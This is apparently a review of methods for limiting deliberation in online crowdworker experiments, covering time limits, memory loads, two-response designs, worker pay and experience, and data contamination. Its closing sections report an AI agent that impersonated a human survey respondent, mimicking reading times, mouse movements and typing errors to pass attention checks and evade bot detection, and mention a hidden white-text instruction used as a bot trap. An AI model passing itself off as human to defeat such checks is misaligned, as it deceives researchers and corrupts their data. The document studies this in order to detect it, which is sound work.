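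Crowdworkers may also skim in a reading pilot, and a limit based on their reading times is then too short for anyone who reads properly. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) set a 28-second limit after 101 Mechanical Turk workers took a typical 27.3 seconds to read an argument. One of the published arguments is about 175 words long. Finishing it in 28 seconds means reading 375 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, and leaves no time to choose an answer.

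A single fixed time limit puts workers under more pressure on some questions than on others. Suppose an experimenter pilots a 20-word question and an 80-word question. One group of workers reads each question and picks an option at random, while another group answers properly at its own pace. The times in this example are invented.

| Seconds | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and clicking, median | 5 | 20 |
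| Reading and clicking, 90th percentile | 7 | 27 |
| Answering, first quartile | 9 | 24 |
| Answering, median | 14 | 30 |

Subtracting the median reading time from the median answering time gives a rough thinking time of 9 seconds for the short question and 10 seconds for the long one, so the two need about the same amount of thought. A 10-second limit leaves a typical reader 5 seconds to think about the short question, roughly half the usual time, but runs out halfway through the text of the long one. A 25-second limit leaves 5 seconds to think about the long question and 20 seconds to think about the short one, twice the usual time. With either limit, the experimenter might conclude that one question depends more on deliberation than the other, when they differ only in length.

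Setting each deadline at the first quartile gives 9 seconds for the short question and 24 for the long one, which leaves a typical reader 4 seconds to think in both cases. The limits are still unequal for slow readers. Someone at the 90th percentile reads the short question in 7 seconds and has 2 seconds left, but needs 27 seconds to read the long question and can't finish it in time. The experimenter could shorten the text or move the background information to a separate timed screen.

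According to Heitz, each person's time limit should ideally be based on their own untimed responses. This suits laboratory tasks with hundreds of quick trials, but a crowdworker who answers five or ten questions provides too little data to set an individual limit.

Testing several limits is more practical. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) compared limits of 6, 9 and 20 seconds, and people made smaller errors with 20 seconds than with 6 or 9. An experimenter who had tried only the two shorter limits might have concluded that the time limit had little effect on errors.

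### Whether 10 seconds is short enough

Most experimenters have picked a round number for the time limit instead of basing it on pilot data. The 10-second limit became common after David Rand and colleagues used it in 2012, in the game that Bouwmeester and colleagues later repeated. Rand's group found that people who decided quickly contributed more to the common fund, and argued from this that cooperation is intuitive.

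Capraro and Cococcioni object that 10 seconds is relatively long and probably gives people time to do some reasoning. In *Cognitive foundations of cooperation revisited*, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2017) re-examined Rand and colleagues' data and found that the vast majority of decisions took more than four seconds, even under time pressure. They consider it a mistake to call decisions intuitive just because they were faster than another group's, without considering how long they took.

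The 2021 experiments by Isler and colleagues support the critics. In the first experiment, 93.6 percent of hurried participants met a 10-second limit, and they took about 6 seconds on average. But they rated how deliberately they had decided at an average of 2.23 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.29 in a group without a limit. Chance could easily produce that difference. People can't always judge their own thinking accurately, but the ratings give no sign that the limit reduced deliberation.

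The researchers then tried shorter limits in a pilot with 91 people. Only 27.3 percent met a 4-second limit, while 64.3 percent met a 5-second limit and 70.0 percent a 6-second one. They chose 5 seconds for their second experiment, and the average decision time fell to 5.2 seconds, only a second less than with the 10-second limit.

The results for cooperation also changed. With the 10-second limit, hurried participants contributed about as much as those who had to wait, but with the 5-second limit they contributed slightly less (62 percent of their money against 65 percent). Rand and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite. The evidence for the difference under the 5-second limit is modest (p = 0.043), so the two experiments may not really disagree.

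A 10-second limit may still be short enough for other tasks. The table compares several limits with the median time people took without a limit.

| Task | Limit | Median without a limit | Limit as a share of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isler and Yilmaz's reasoning problems | 5 s | 18 s | 28% |
| Isler and Yilmaz's reasoning problems | 10 s | 18 s | 56% |
| Sultan and colleagues' headlines | 6 s | 6.9 s | 87% |
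| Barcelo and Capraro's honesty task | 15 s | 15 s | 100% |
| Cooperation in the moral punishment experiment | 5 s | 3.6 s | 139% |

In the table, 5 seconds was the shortest limit for reasoning problems but the longest for a decision about cooperating. Isler and Yilmaz criticise the usual limits as arbitrary, although they used the most common ones in order to test them. They suggest that future experimenters estimate suitable limits from untimed responses.

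Calibrating the limit only partly answers Myrseth and Wollbrant's objection. If the limit is well below the untimed median, people have less time than they would normally take, but some may still deliberate.

### What browsers add

Crowdworkers use their own devices and internet connections, so the same limit may not give everyone the same amount of time to answer. If the clock starts before the question has finished loading, a worker with a slow connection loses part of the limit. A one-second delay takes up a fifth of a 5-second limit but hardly matters with a 60-second one. Experimenters can load any images in advance, start the clock in the worker's browser once the question is visible, and record the response time there rather than on the server.

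Phone users also need more time when a long question pushes the answer options off the screen, because they have to scroll to reach them. Isler and Yilmaz allowed only laptops and desktop computers. An experimenter who wants to allow phones should include them in the pilot and check that the conditions have similar shares of phone users.

Workers may also be looking at another browser tab when a timed question appears. A button that starts each question ensures they are present when the clock begins. In an untimed group, switching tabs can inflate response times, and some workers may be switching to search for the answer. Browsers can detect when a page is hidden, so the experimenter can record how often and for how long this happens, and exclude the affected response times when setting a deadline.

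Browsers slow down timers in hidden tabs, so a countdown that subtracts one at every tick may run late. The program should instead compare the current time with the time the question appeared. It should also save that starting time so that workers can't reset the limit by reloading the page.

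## Adding a memory load, and asking for a fast answer and then a slow one

A memory task leaves people less working memory to think with but lets them take as long as they like to answer. Online, the experimenter has to stop people from writing down what they are supposed to remember. Many researchers combine the task with the two-response design, in which people give a fast answer and then an unhurried one. This design needs far fewer participants than a comparison of separate groups. Second answers are about as accurate as those of people who answer only once at their own pace, although there are signs that people put less effort into a question they have already answered.

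### The steps of a memory task

Bago and De Neys used a typical procedure with 99 workers from the Crowdflower platform. Workers saw four dots scattered over a 3 × 3 grid for 2 seconds, then the dots disappeared and a reasoning problem appeared. They chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then picked the pattern they had seen from four options. The software told them whether they were right. They had practised the problems and the memory task beforehand, first separately and then together.

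The memory test is necessary because people can free up working memory by letting themselves forget the dots. Each question also needs a new pattern, since people would soon learn a repeated one.

Isler and Yilmaz mention three common kinds of load, which pose different problems online.

| Task | What people do | Difficulty online |
|---|---|---|
| Dot pattern | Remember it, then pick it out or rebuild it | People can photograph or sketch it |
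| Digits or letters | Remember the string, then report it | People can write it down in a second or two |
| Musical tones | Classify each tone as it plays, while answering | People need working sound and must respond throughout |

People can repeat digits silently, which may interfere with reading the question. Dots are harder to put into words. Tones keep people busy the whole time, whereas someone remembering dots might stop thinking about them for a few seconds. People also can't photograph tones, as they could dots. In Deck and colleagues' laboratory experiment, digits and spoken letters lowered accuracy more than dots did.

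Other comparisons between load tasks are hard to interpret. In the experiments on sharing money that Tinghög and colleagues review, a running memory task led people to choose equal splits more often (136 participants), while remembering a seven-digit number had no effect on how much people gave (348 participants). But the two experiments also gave people different choices. In a further experiment with 405 participants, load reduced gifts to charity early in the session and increased them later.

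People can also compensate for a load by taking longer. When 82 people searched for digits while judging moral dilemmas, the search didn't change their judgments, but it added 0.75 seconds to the time they took to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Detecting this effect required recording response times as well as answers.

### Setting the difficulty

An experimenter can make a dot pattern harder to remember by adding dots, enlarging the grid, scattering the dots or showing them more briefly. For their light load, Johnson and colleagues used three dots in a column, which are easy to remember as a line. A light load makes a good comparison condition because people given it go through the same steps as people given the heavy load.

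Two experiments in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* show how easily a load can become too hard. With four crosses and a 6-second deadline, the researchers excluded 5 of 240 participants for missing more than two deadlines or failing more than half of the memory tests. With five crosses, a larger grid and a 5.5-second deadline, they excluded 43. Because the grid and the deadline changed together, the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

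Combining a load with a deadline creates the same ambiguity in the results. *The Dual Process model* reports an experiment in which people judged whether someone had intentionally caused a side effect. Those under both a memory load and time pressure rated good side effects as less intentional than a control group did, whether the load was heavy or light. The amount they had to remember may therefore have mattered less than the time pressure, or than having a second task at all. Ratings of bad side effects didn't change, possibly because they were already close to the top of the scale.

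The experimenter could also use a pilot to test several patterns and choose one that people nearly always remember when they have nothing else to do, but sometimes forget while solving a problem.

### Photographs, notes and two distant keys

A worker at home can photograph the dots, take a screenshot or copy them onto paper. A worker who does this has nothing to remember and passes every memory test, so a perfect score doesn't show whether someone memorized the dots or cheated.

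Isler and Yilmaz made cheating harder by showing the pattern only while participants held down both the Escape and Backspace keys, which are at opposite ends of the keyboard. With both hands busy, participants couldn't easily pick up a phone or take a screenshot. The pattern stayed up for at most 5 seconds, and participants practised the procedure first.

The researchers conclude that their method eliminates the possibility of cheating. This is too strong, because a participant can let go of the keys and immediately sketch the four dots. Showing the question at once, with a deadline, would leave less time for that. The experimenter can also ask at the end whether participants made notes, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

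Participants picked the right pattern 84.2 percent of the time with four dots in a 3 × 3 grid, and 87.3 percent of the time with five dots in a 4 × 4 grid. Some of these were lucky guesses. If people either remember the pattern or guess among the four options, the share they remember is

m = (A − 0.25) / 0.75,

where A is the share of correct choices. This gives 79 percent for the smaller grid and 83 percent for the larger one. Bago and De Neys's workers, who failed 11 percent of the tests, remembered about 85 percent of their patterns.

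People did no worse with the larger grid, although one would have expected a drop because its pattern is harder to remember in full. Chance could explain the 3-point difference. The multiple-choice test may also have prevented a drop, because people can pass it by remembering only part of the pattern, and a partial memory helps more with the larger grid. Suppose that somebody remembers only two of the dots, and that the three wrong options are random patterns. Those two dots appear in 16 percent of the wrong patterns in the 3 × 3 grid and 8 percent in the 4 × 4 grid. If this person rules out every option that lacks either dot and guesses among the rest, they will be right about 78 percent of the time with the smaller grid and 88 percent with the larger one.

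Accuracy on the reasoning problems was, if anything, slightly lower with the larger grid. This is evidence against another possible explanation for why memory accuracy stayed up, which is that people took more notes with the harder pattern. People who had copied the dots would have solved the reasoning problems as well as the control group.

These figures show that most people were trying to remember something, but not that the two loads were equally heavy. Wrong options that differ from the right one by a single dot would make a stricter test. Asking people to rebuild the pattern by clicking on squares would be stricter still, since they would have to produce the one correct pattern out of 126 for four dots in the small grid, or out of 4,368 for five dots in the large one.

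The load may also have made people hurry. They took a median of 78 or 79 seconds over the five problems, compared with 93 and 87 seconds in the two control groups. Perhaps they wanted to report the dots before forgetting them. If so, part of the load's effect on accuracy came from time pressure that people put on themselves.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a group under memory load with a control group shows how much accuracy falls on average, but not which people would have changed their minds with more thought. To find that out, the experimenter has to ask each person twice.

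In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, and then to take as long as they liked over a second one. People spent little time rethinking and hardly ever changed their answers. The researchers relied on instructions to keep the first answer intuitive. They asked participants to confirm that it was the first to come to mind, and dropped the rare cases where they said it wasn't. Bago and De Neys object that people may have thought before answering, and may not know which answer occurred to them first.

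Bago and De Neys therefore ran four experiments with about 100 workers each. The first relied on instructions alone. The second added a 3-second deadline, the third a memory task, and the fourth both. Earlier researchers who tried deadlines had to allow 12 seconds because their problems were long. Bago and De Neys shortened the text and showed it one line at a time, so that workers had only the last part to read when the timer started.

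In one problem, a study includes clowns and accountants, and person L is funny. The last screen adds that there are 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and asks whether person L is more likely to be a clown or an accountant. The stereotype suggests a clown, but the numbers favor an accountant. Other problems are syllogisms in which the conclusion's believability conflicts with its logical validity. Each pair of fast and slow answers falls into one of four patterns.

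| First answer | Final answer | Clown-type problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

On the clown-type problems, 40 percent of final answers were right, and in three quarters of those cases the first answer had been right too. On syllogisms, 88 percent of the right final answers followed a right first answer. Under the corrective account, most right final answers should follow a wrong first answer.

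The table also shows that a second chance helped little. Workers corrected about 15 percent of their wrong first answers on the clown-type problems and 11 percent on the syllogisms. They also abandoned some right answers, so accuracy rose by only 7 and 2 percentage points, respectively. People who changed their minds had been less confident in their first answer and took longer over the second, as one would expect if doubt makes people deliberate.

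Neither the deadline nor the memory task reduced the number of people who were right both times. If anything, workers with the memory task did better. Their first answers were right on 38 percent of the clown-type problems and 49 percent of the syllogisms, compared with 30 and 39 percent for workers who received only instructions. Their final answers were also better (45 and 54 percent against 36 and 42), although by then they had nothing to remember. It is more likely that the memory experiment had better reasoners, or lost its worst trials, than that remembering dots helps people reason. Bago and De Neys recruited the workers for each experiment separately and dropped the trials on which workers forgot the dots. The gain from first to final answer was only slightly larger with the memory task than without it, which still suggests that most of the correct first answers needed little working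 memory.

### How many correct first answers are guesses

Every problem had only two options, so some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that workers did much better on control problems, in which the tempting answer was also the right one, whereas somebody who guesses would do equally badly on both. This shows that not everybody guessed, but some people still may have.

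The control problems give a rough estimate of how often workers guessed. About 8 percent of first answers to the clown-type control problems were wrong, as were about 23 percent of those to the control syllogisms. If every wrong answer was a guess, and guesses were right half the time, workers guessed on about 16 percent of the clown-type problems and 45 percent of the syllogisms. The second figure is probably too high, because people can misjudge a syllogism without guessing. On the problems with a conflict, 33 percent of first answers to the clown-type problems and 46 percent of those to the syllogisms were right. Lucky guesses could account for up to 8 and 23 percentage points of these, respectively, which leaves roughly a quarter of first answers to each kind of problem that were right for some other reason.

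Bago and De Neys also argue that the workers were too consistent to be guessing. On average, a single pattern from the table accounted for 85 percent of a worker's answers to the clown-type problems and 74 percent of their answers to the syllogisms. But somebody who answered four problems by flipping a coin, and never changed an answer, would average 69 percent. The consistency is therefore good evidence against guessing on the clown-type problems but weak evidence against it on the syllogisms.

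The finding also may not extend to harder problems. When Lawson and colleagues gave the bat-and-ball problem to 88 people in a pilot, 8 got it right at first and 28 on the second attempt, so at most 29 percent of those who ended up right had started out right. The clown problem only requires noticing which group is much larger, whereas getting to "5 cents" takes some arithmetic unless a person has practised such problems.

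Researchers who have people think aloud report different results. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd puts the rate of correct answers without reflection at around 20 to 80 percent, with the higher rates coming from the bat-and-ball problem. Byrd also notes that Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, who reported 59 studies of the problem in 2023, doubt that most correct answers to it are intuitive. The researchers agree that some correct answers are intuitive but disagree about how many. Their methods may explain part of the disagreement, since people can reflect without saying so aloud, and a person told to blurt out an answer may give one they would have rejected a second later.

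### Whether the first answer affects the second

People may keep their first answer because they have already given it. If so, the second answer understates what deliberation could have achieved. Isler and Yilmaz even showed participants their first answer again and asked them to revise or confirm it.

The obvious test is to compare second answers with those of people who answer only once. In Lawson and colleagues' main experiment, second answers were about as accurate as the control group's (59.1 against 58.9 percent). After the researchers adjusted for scores on reflection and numeracy tests, the rough 95 percent range for the difference ran from 5 points worse to 3 points better for second answers. Isler and Yilmaz also found no significant difference between second answers and the control group's.

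This supports treating the second answer as ordinary, unhurried thinking. However, the instructions for the second answer asked people to reflect, wait or explain themselves, which the control group did not have to do. A fairer comparison is with people who received similar instructions but had not already given a hurried answer.

| | Only answer | Second of two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Isler and Yilmaz, 10-second delay | 2.22 of 5 | 2.12 of 5 |
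| Isler and Yilmaz, written justification | 2.55 of 5 | 2.22 of 5 |
| Lawson and colleagues, instruction to reflect | 61.6% | 59.1% |

The second answers were worse in all three rows, but the evidence is modest. Chance could easily explain the first row, and the second is only just significant (p of about 0.045, in a comparison that Isler and Yilmaz hadn't planned). Lawson and colleagues report p = 0.037 for the third, but 0.061 after accounting for who knew the relevant rules. Response times also suggest that people thought less about a question they had already answered. People who had to justify their only answer took about 78 seconds per question, while those who had already given a hurried answer took 41 seconds over the second one, even though the software also made them wait at least 10 seconds.

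Knowing they can answer again might affect people's first answers. In Lawson and colleagues' pilot, only 9 percent of people who knew they would get another try solved the bat-and-ball problem on their first, compared with 22 percent of those who had to answer fast and only once. Perhaps people try less hard when they can correct themselves later. But in the main experiment the two figures were close (50.7 and 52.2 percent), and in Isler and Yilmaz's study, participants' first answers were no worse than those of people who had the same 5-second limit and only one answer.

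A bigger problem with those first answers is that most were late. Participants met the 5-second limit on 24 percent of questions in one version and 28 percent in the other, with median times of 9 and 8 seconds. To call the first answer intuitive, an experimenter needs a limit that people meet, and preferably a memory task as well.

### Statistical power and what it costs

The main advantage of asking twice is that each person's slow answers can be compared with their own fast ones. Some people solve nearly all of the problems and others almost none, and this variation makes the effect of the manipulation hard to detect when comparing separate groups. Subtracting each person's first score from their second removes most of this variation.

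Let r be the correlation between people's first and second scores. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d, the total number of people is roughly

32 / d² with two separate groups, and 16 (1 − r) / d² with two answers per person.

In the version of Isler and Yilmaz's design without written justifications, the average score rose from 1.65 on the first answers to 2.12 on the second (d of about 0.29). The published results imply a correlation of about 0.84 between people's first and second scores. Detecting this difference would take around 375 people split into separate groups, but only about 30 if each person answers twice. The extra answers added little time. The whole study took a median of 492 seconds, compared with 458 for the control group that went straight to the problems. Isler and Yilmaz recommend the design for researchers with limited funds.

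The reduction in sample size is partly overstated if people keep their first answers out of habit, because that also raises the correlation between the two answers. The answers also differ in more than deliberation, since by the second one people have read the question twice and attempted it twice. An additional group that answers every question twice without pressure would show the effect of a second look by itself. Experimenters still need a control group, and comparisons with it take as many people as any other comparison between groups.

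When a memory task is given to one group and not to another, each person answers each question only once, so no earlier answer to that question can influence them. However, the load has a small effect, so these experiments need large samples. Combining the memory task with a two-response design reduces the number of people needed, but it also produces more unusable answers. When Bago and De Neys used both a deadline and a memory task, they had to drop 16.7 percent of trials.

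They also wanted to know whether a load stops people from correcting themselves, so workers in that experiment had to remember the dots until they gave their final answer. But workers changed a wrong answer to a right one on only 58 of the 764 remaining trials, too few to tell. An experimenter who wants to study corrections needs questions on which people often change their minds, such as the bat-and-ball problem in Lawson and colleagues' pilot.

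For opinions, which have no right answer, the experimenter can measure how much people's answers change instead of sorting them into four patterns. In *Reasoning about climate change*, participants rated their agreement with each argument from 0 to 100, first intuitively and then after reflection. Evans and colleagues asked forecasting-style questions and collected three probabilities from each person, which shows when people's views settle as well as whether they change.

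## How crowdworkers' pay, experience and tools change the results

Crowdworkers earn more per hour if they answer quickly, many have seen the Cognitive Reflection Test before, and all can use a search engine or a chatbot while they work. Hurrying and familiarity should make a deadline look less harmful than it is for other people, because workers would deliberate less even without one. Outside help can make a deadline look more harmful. If people in the control condition look answers up and people with a deadline have no time to, the deadline will seem to lower accuracy even if it changes nobody's thinking. Familiarity and outside help are both common, but there is little sign that hurrying for money greatly reduces crowdworkers' accuracy on reasoning problems.

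### What a minute of thought costs a worker

In this invented example, a study pays $0.05 per question, and a worker gets 45 percent right when taking 20 seconds per question and 55 percent right when taking 60 seconds. The table shows the worker's hourly pay with and without a bonus of $0.05 for each correct answer.

| | 20 seconds per question | 60 seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per hour | 180 | 60 |
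| Hourly pay without a bonus | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| Hourly pay with the bonus | $13.05 | $4.65 |

The bonus widens the gap in hourly pay from $6.00 to $8.40, because a fast worker collects it on more questions. If the worker could earn $9.00 an hour in other studies, thinking for 40 more seconds costs $0.10 in lost pay. The extra time raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so the bonus would have to be $1.00 per correct answer to make up for that loss. A worker with no other study to move on to loses no pay by thinking longer, so even a small bonus is worth some effort.

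Small bonuses are therefore a weak test of whether workers are withholding effort. On the same assumptions, Isler and Yilmaz's bonus of £0.20 per correct answer would pay an average of 2 pence for 40 seconds of thought, or £1.80 an hour.

Some tasks have paid far less than the one in the table. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, analysed judgments by Mechanical Turk workers who were paid $0.01 each time they decided whether a web address matched a name in a news article. A common guideline at the time was to pay at least $0.10 a minute, which workers could earn only by making a judgment every 6 seconds. But judgments were more accurate when workers took more than 80 seconds, a pace that paid less than $0.45 an hour. Accuracy fell for extremely slow judgments, probably because some workers accepted a task and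 then did something else.

This doesn't show that the fast workers would have done better by slowing down. Venanzi and colleagues also looked at 13 individual items and found slower workers clearly more accurate on three and clearly less accurate on two. The right pace depends on the item. "Southern Avenue" is ambiguous enough that a worker may have to open the linked page, while a worker can judge "Switzerland" at a glance.

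Isler and Yilmaz's 20-second delay is better evidence about reasoning problems. A worker who has to wait 20 seconds earns nothing extra by deciding in 10, so the delay should have raised accuracy if haste had been lowering it in the control group. Accuracy hardly changed, although some workers may have spent the wait looking at another browser tab. The 5-second limit lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so workers in the control group were deliberating to some extent. They were not rushing through the questions, though they may still have thought less than students in a laboratory would.

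Other studies may pay less or be more boring, so their workers may rush even without a deadline. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the control group's median response time with the time it takes to read the question and click. If the two are close, a deadline can remove almost no deliberation, and a null result is weak evidence about whether the question needs it.

### Guessing 50 percent or looking it up

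An accuracy bonus can also tempt workers to look up answers online. In their pilot on Mechanical Turk, Evans and colleagues found it hard to design payments that would make workers try their best, rather than answer 50 percent to everything, without also encouraging them to look up the answers to the Fermi comparisons.

Suppose each question pays a bonus of 20 cents times (1 minus the squared error).

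| What the worker does | Expected squared error | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Says 50% without reading the question | 0.25 | 15.0 cents |
| Thinks, is right 70% of the time, and says 70% | 0.21 | 15.8 cents |
| Looks up the answer | 0 | 20.0 cents |

Compared with workers who don't read the question, those who think about it earn 0.8 cents more and those who look up the answer earn 5 cents more. Even if the experimenter paid only for scores better than 0.25, so that workers who automatically answered 50 percent earned nothing, those who looked up the answer would still earn six times as much as those who thought about it. Raising the stakes would increase both rewards in proportion.

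For the main study, Evans and colleagues used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. They had little reason to cheat and lost no pay by thinking slowly. But they probably enjoy this kind of thinking more than most people, so their gains from extra time may not carry over to crowdworkers.

Crowdworkers aren't tempted to search for answers that don't exist online, as in Salikutluk and Jäkel's study of numerical estimates. But they may still be tempted to ask a chatbot, which can work out an estimate even for a new question.

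### Workers who have seen the questions before

People who have seen the CRT before score higher on it. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, asked 142 online volunteers whether they recognised the three problems. More than half had seen at least one, and those who had solved 2.36 problems on average, compared with 1.48 for the rest. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found a smaller difference (d = 0.41) in a community sample of 2,272 people, 44 percent of whom had taken the test or a similar one.

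Memory probably explains only part of the difference in scores between experienced and inexperienced participants. Stieger and Reips found that the experienced participants were younger and better educated, so they might have scored higher anyway. But Haigh found that people who had seen a particular problem before nearly always solved it, which suggests that many already knew the answer.

Neither sample consisted of crowdworkers, who have more chances to see the test. In *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson cite an estimate that Mechanical Turk had only about 7,300 active participants, who reported having done more than 300 experimental tasks. In *Online panels in social science research*, Mechanical Turk workers did about as well on a version of the CRT as students at top universities. They solved 1.18 more questions than attentive participants from Prime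 Panels, a service that recruits from market research panels. People who said they had seen the CRT before scored higher, even when the analysis adjusted for other characteristics.

*Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) reports three studies with 3,660 people in total. How long workers had spent on Mechanical Turk affected how they answered the bat-and-ball problem, and even problems that merely resembled it. Yet they solved it no more often than 1,238 people from a commercial panel who had seen the Cognitive Reflection Test less. This comparison and the other one used different panels and questions, which may be why only the other found that Mechanical Turk workers did better. Similar averages can also hide a difference if some workers remember the answer and others answer carelessly because they are tired of the question.

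Somebody who remembers that the answer to the bat-and-ball problem is "5 cents" can answer correctly in two seconds or while memorizing a pattern of dots. If a share k of both groups remembers the answers, the measured effect of a deadline is about (1 − k) times its effect on everybody else. If half the sample remembers them, the measured effect halves, and the experiment needs four times as many people to detect it. Few samples can have that many people who remember the answers to the whole test, because control groups still get many answers wrong.

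Woike found that scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) with new numbers correlated more strongly with other measures that the CRT should predict. Changing the numbers also makes it easier to spot people who recite the old answer to the bat-and-ball problem, because "5 cents" is then neither the correct answer nor the lure. People who remember the trick can still solve the problem with new numbers, so entirely new problems are safer.

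Many experimenters ask people afterwards whether they recognised the questions, and drop those who did. This is risky in an experiment with a deadline, because hurried people may be less likely to notice that they have seen a question before. The experimenter would then remove more of the experienced people from the control group than from the deadline group.

### Differences between platforms

The same experiment can give quite different results on two platforms. Krefeld-Schwalb and her colleagues ran five studies with over 11,000 people from ten online panels and one student laboratory. In the first, 6,438 people completed identical questionnaires that included several well-known experiments. One tested whether people are more likely to agree to donate their organs when agreement is the default. Another, a framing problem about an unusual disease, described the results of two health programmes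 as either lives saved or lives lost.

The table compares the two platforms that academic researchers use most. It gives attentiveness and experience in standard deviations from the average participant, and the researchers measured attentiveness by how long people took.

| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the default (d) | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Effect of framing (d) | 0.31 | 0.96 |
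| Attentiveness | −0.23 | 0.25 |
| Experience with these experiments | 1.33 | −0.03 |

A researcher using Mechanical Turk would conclude that defaults matter much more than framing, while one using Prolific would conclude the opposite. The reversal recurred in a second study with 1,057 new people. No panel gave larger effects in every experiment, so the differences can't be explained by some panels having better participants. Excluding people who failed an attention check didn't change the pattern.

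Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues attribute much of the difference in effects between panels to participants' attentiveness, experience and two kinds of intelligence (the ability to solve new problems and acquired knowledge). People who took longer showed larger framing effects and smaller default effects, while people who had seen the experiments before showed smaller framing effects and larger default effects. Adjusting for the four characteristics reduced the differences in effects between panels by 29 percent in the first study. In the last study, which used better measures, the same adjustment reduced differences between panels by 80 percent, though that figure also includes differences in people's average answers.

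If taking longer causes larger framing effects, a deadline should reduce them, at least for a written problem like this one. Earlier experiments with written problems have produced conflicting results on this, and the evidence here can't settle it because the people who took longer chose to do so and may differ in other ways. Some who answered quickly may not have read far enough to notice how the problem described the programmes.

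None of these experiments imposed a deadline or a memory task, so they give only indirect evidence that the effects of limiting deliberation differ between platforms. They do show that an experimenter should never recruit the control group on one platform and the deadline group on another. Even with random assignment within one platform, the effect may differ in size on another.

### Careless workers and people who don't read English well

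Crowdworkers who click without reading do equally badly with and without a deadline. If they make up a share j of both groups, they shrink an effect of size d to roughly (1 − j)d, and the experiment needs about 1/(1 − j)² times as many participants to detect it. That is 23 percent more participants when j is 10 percent, and nearly three times as many when j is 40 percent.

Estimates of the share of junk data from crowdworkers vary widely. In 2022, two psychologists considered only 2.6 percent of their Mechanical Turk responses usable. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* that this figure is unusually low and that researchers are responsible for the quality of their data. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), Sulik says that the 2022 study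 was long and boring and paid too little, which gave people a reason to rush. He expects 5 to 10 percent of data to be junk, depending on the platform.

Many respondents who look like bots are people. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, and colleagues showed pictures of objects to Mechanical Turk workers with a history of bad data. The objects had different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which is called brinjal in India. Of these workers, 96 percent gave the Indian names, and in video interviews the researchers met people who spoke little or no English.

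Workers with poor English need longer to read, so a 10-second limit may stop them from understanding the question at all. The experimenter will then attribute their lost accuracy to reduced deliberation, which can make the deadline's effect look stronger than it is. Carelessness, by contrast, makes the effect look weaker.

### How many workers use chatbots

A worker can ask a chatbot about a single question, or hand the whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser by itself. Asking about single questions seems common when a study requires written answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 survey on Prolific in which 34.3 percent of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

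*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot, though people also have innocent reasons to copy text. For the main study, the researchers blocked copying and pasting and added tests for bots. Only 4.7 percent of participants then tried to copy or paste, and 1.6 percent wrote the word "hazelnut", following an instruction in white text that people couldn't see. Even so, several participants who had passed every test gave identical nonsensical answers.

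*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* offers more direct evidence, because the researchers compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 with the text they submitted. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9 percent submitted text they could not have typed. These people scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. According to the researchers' simulations, undetected cheating on this scale can shrink effects by 10 percent and increase the necessary sample size by up to 30 percent.

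All of this evidence concerns written answers. Answering a multiple-choice problem takes one click, so workers save less effort by asking a chatbot, but researchers also have no text or keystrokes to check. The rate of chatbot use on multiple-choice reasoning problems could be well below 9 percent, or above it if correct answers earn a bonus.

### Automated respondents and the dispute over detecting them

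Westwood showed that an AI agent can complete a survey convincingly. The agent answered as an invented person with a given age, education and income, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed, and passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. Researchers sometimes try to catch such agents with tasks that are easy for AI and nearly impossible for people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent had been instructed to imitate human limitations and, as expected, refused 97.7 percent of these tasks.

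Two preprints from 2026 estimate how many respondents on the platforms are automated. Andrew Gordon and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 percent of those from any other platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates. About 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, 10 percent on CloudResearch and 40 percent on Mechanical Turk failed their tests, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person.

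Some of the participants who failed were human. If online participants fail as often as people tested in person, and agents always fail, the shares of agents are about 4, 8 and 39 percent. People at home are probably more distracted than people with a researcher watching, so the true shares may be lower, and the preprints may disagree less than they seem to.

Gordon works for Prolific, which funded the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, the test covered only five agents, and a detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of people could still make no mistakes in 124 attempts. Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can verify the claims, because Prolific hasn't made the detector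 available to other researchers.

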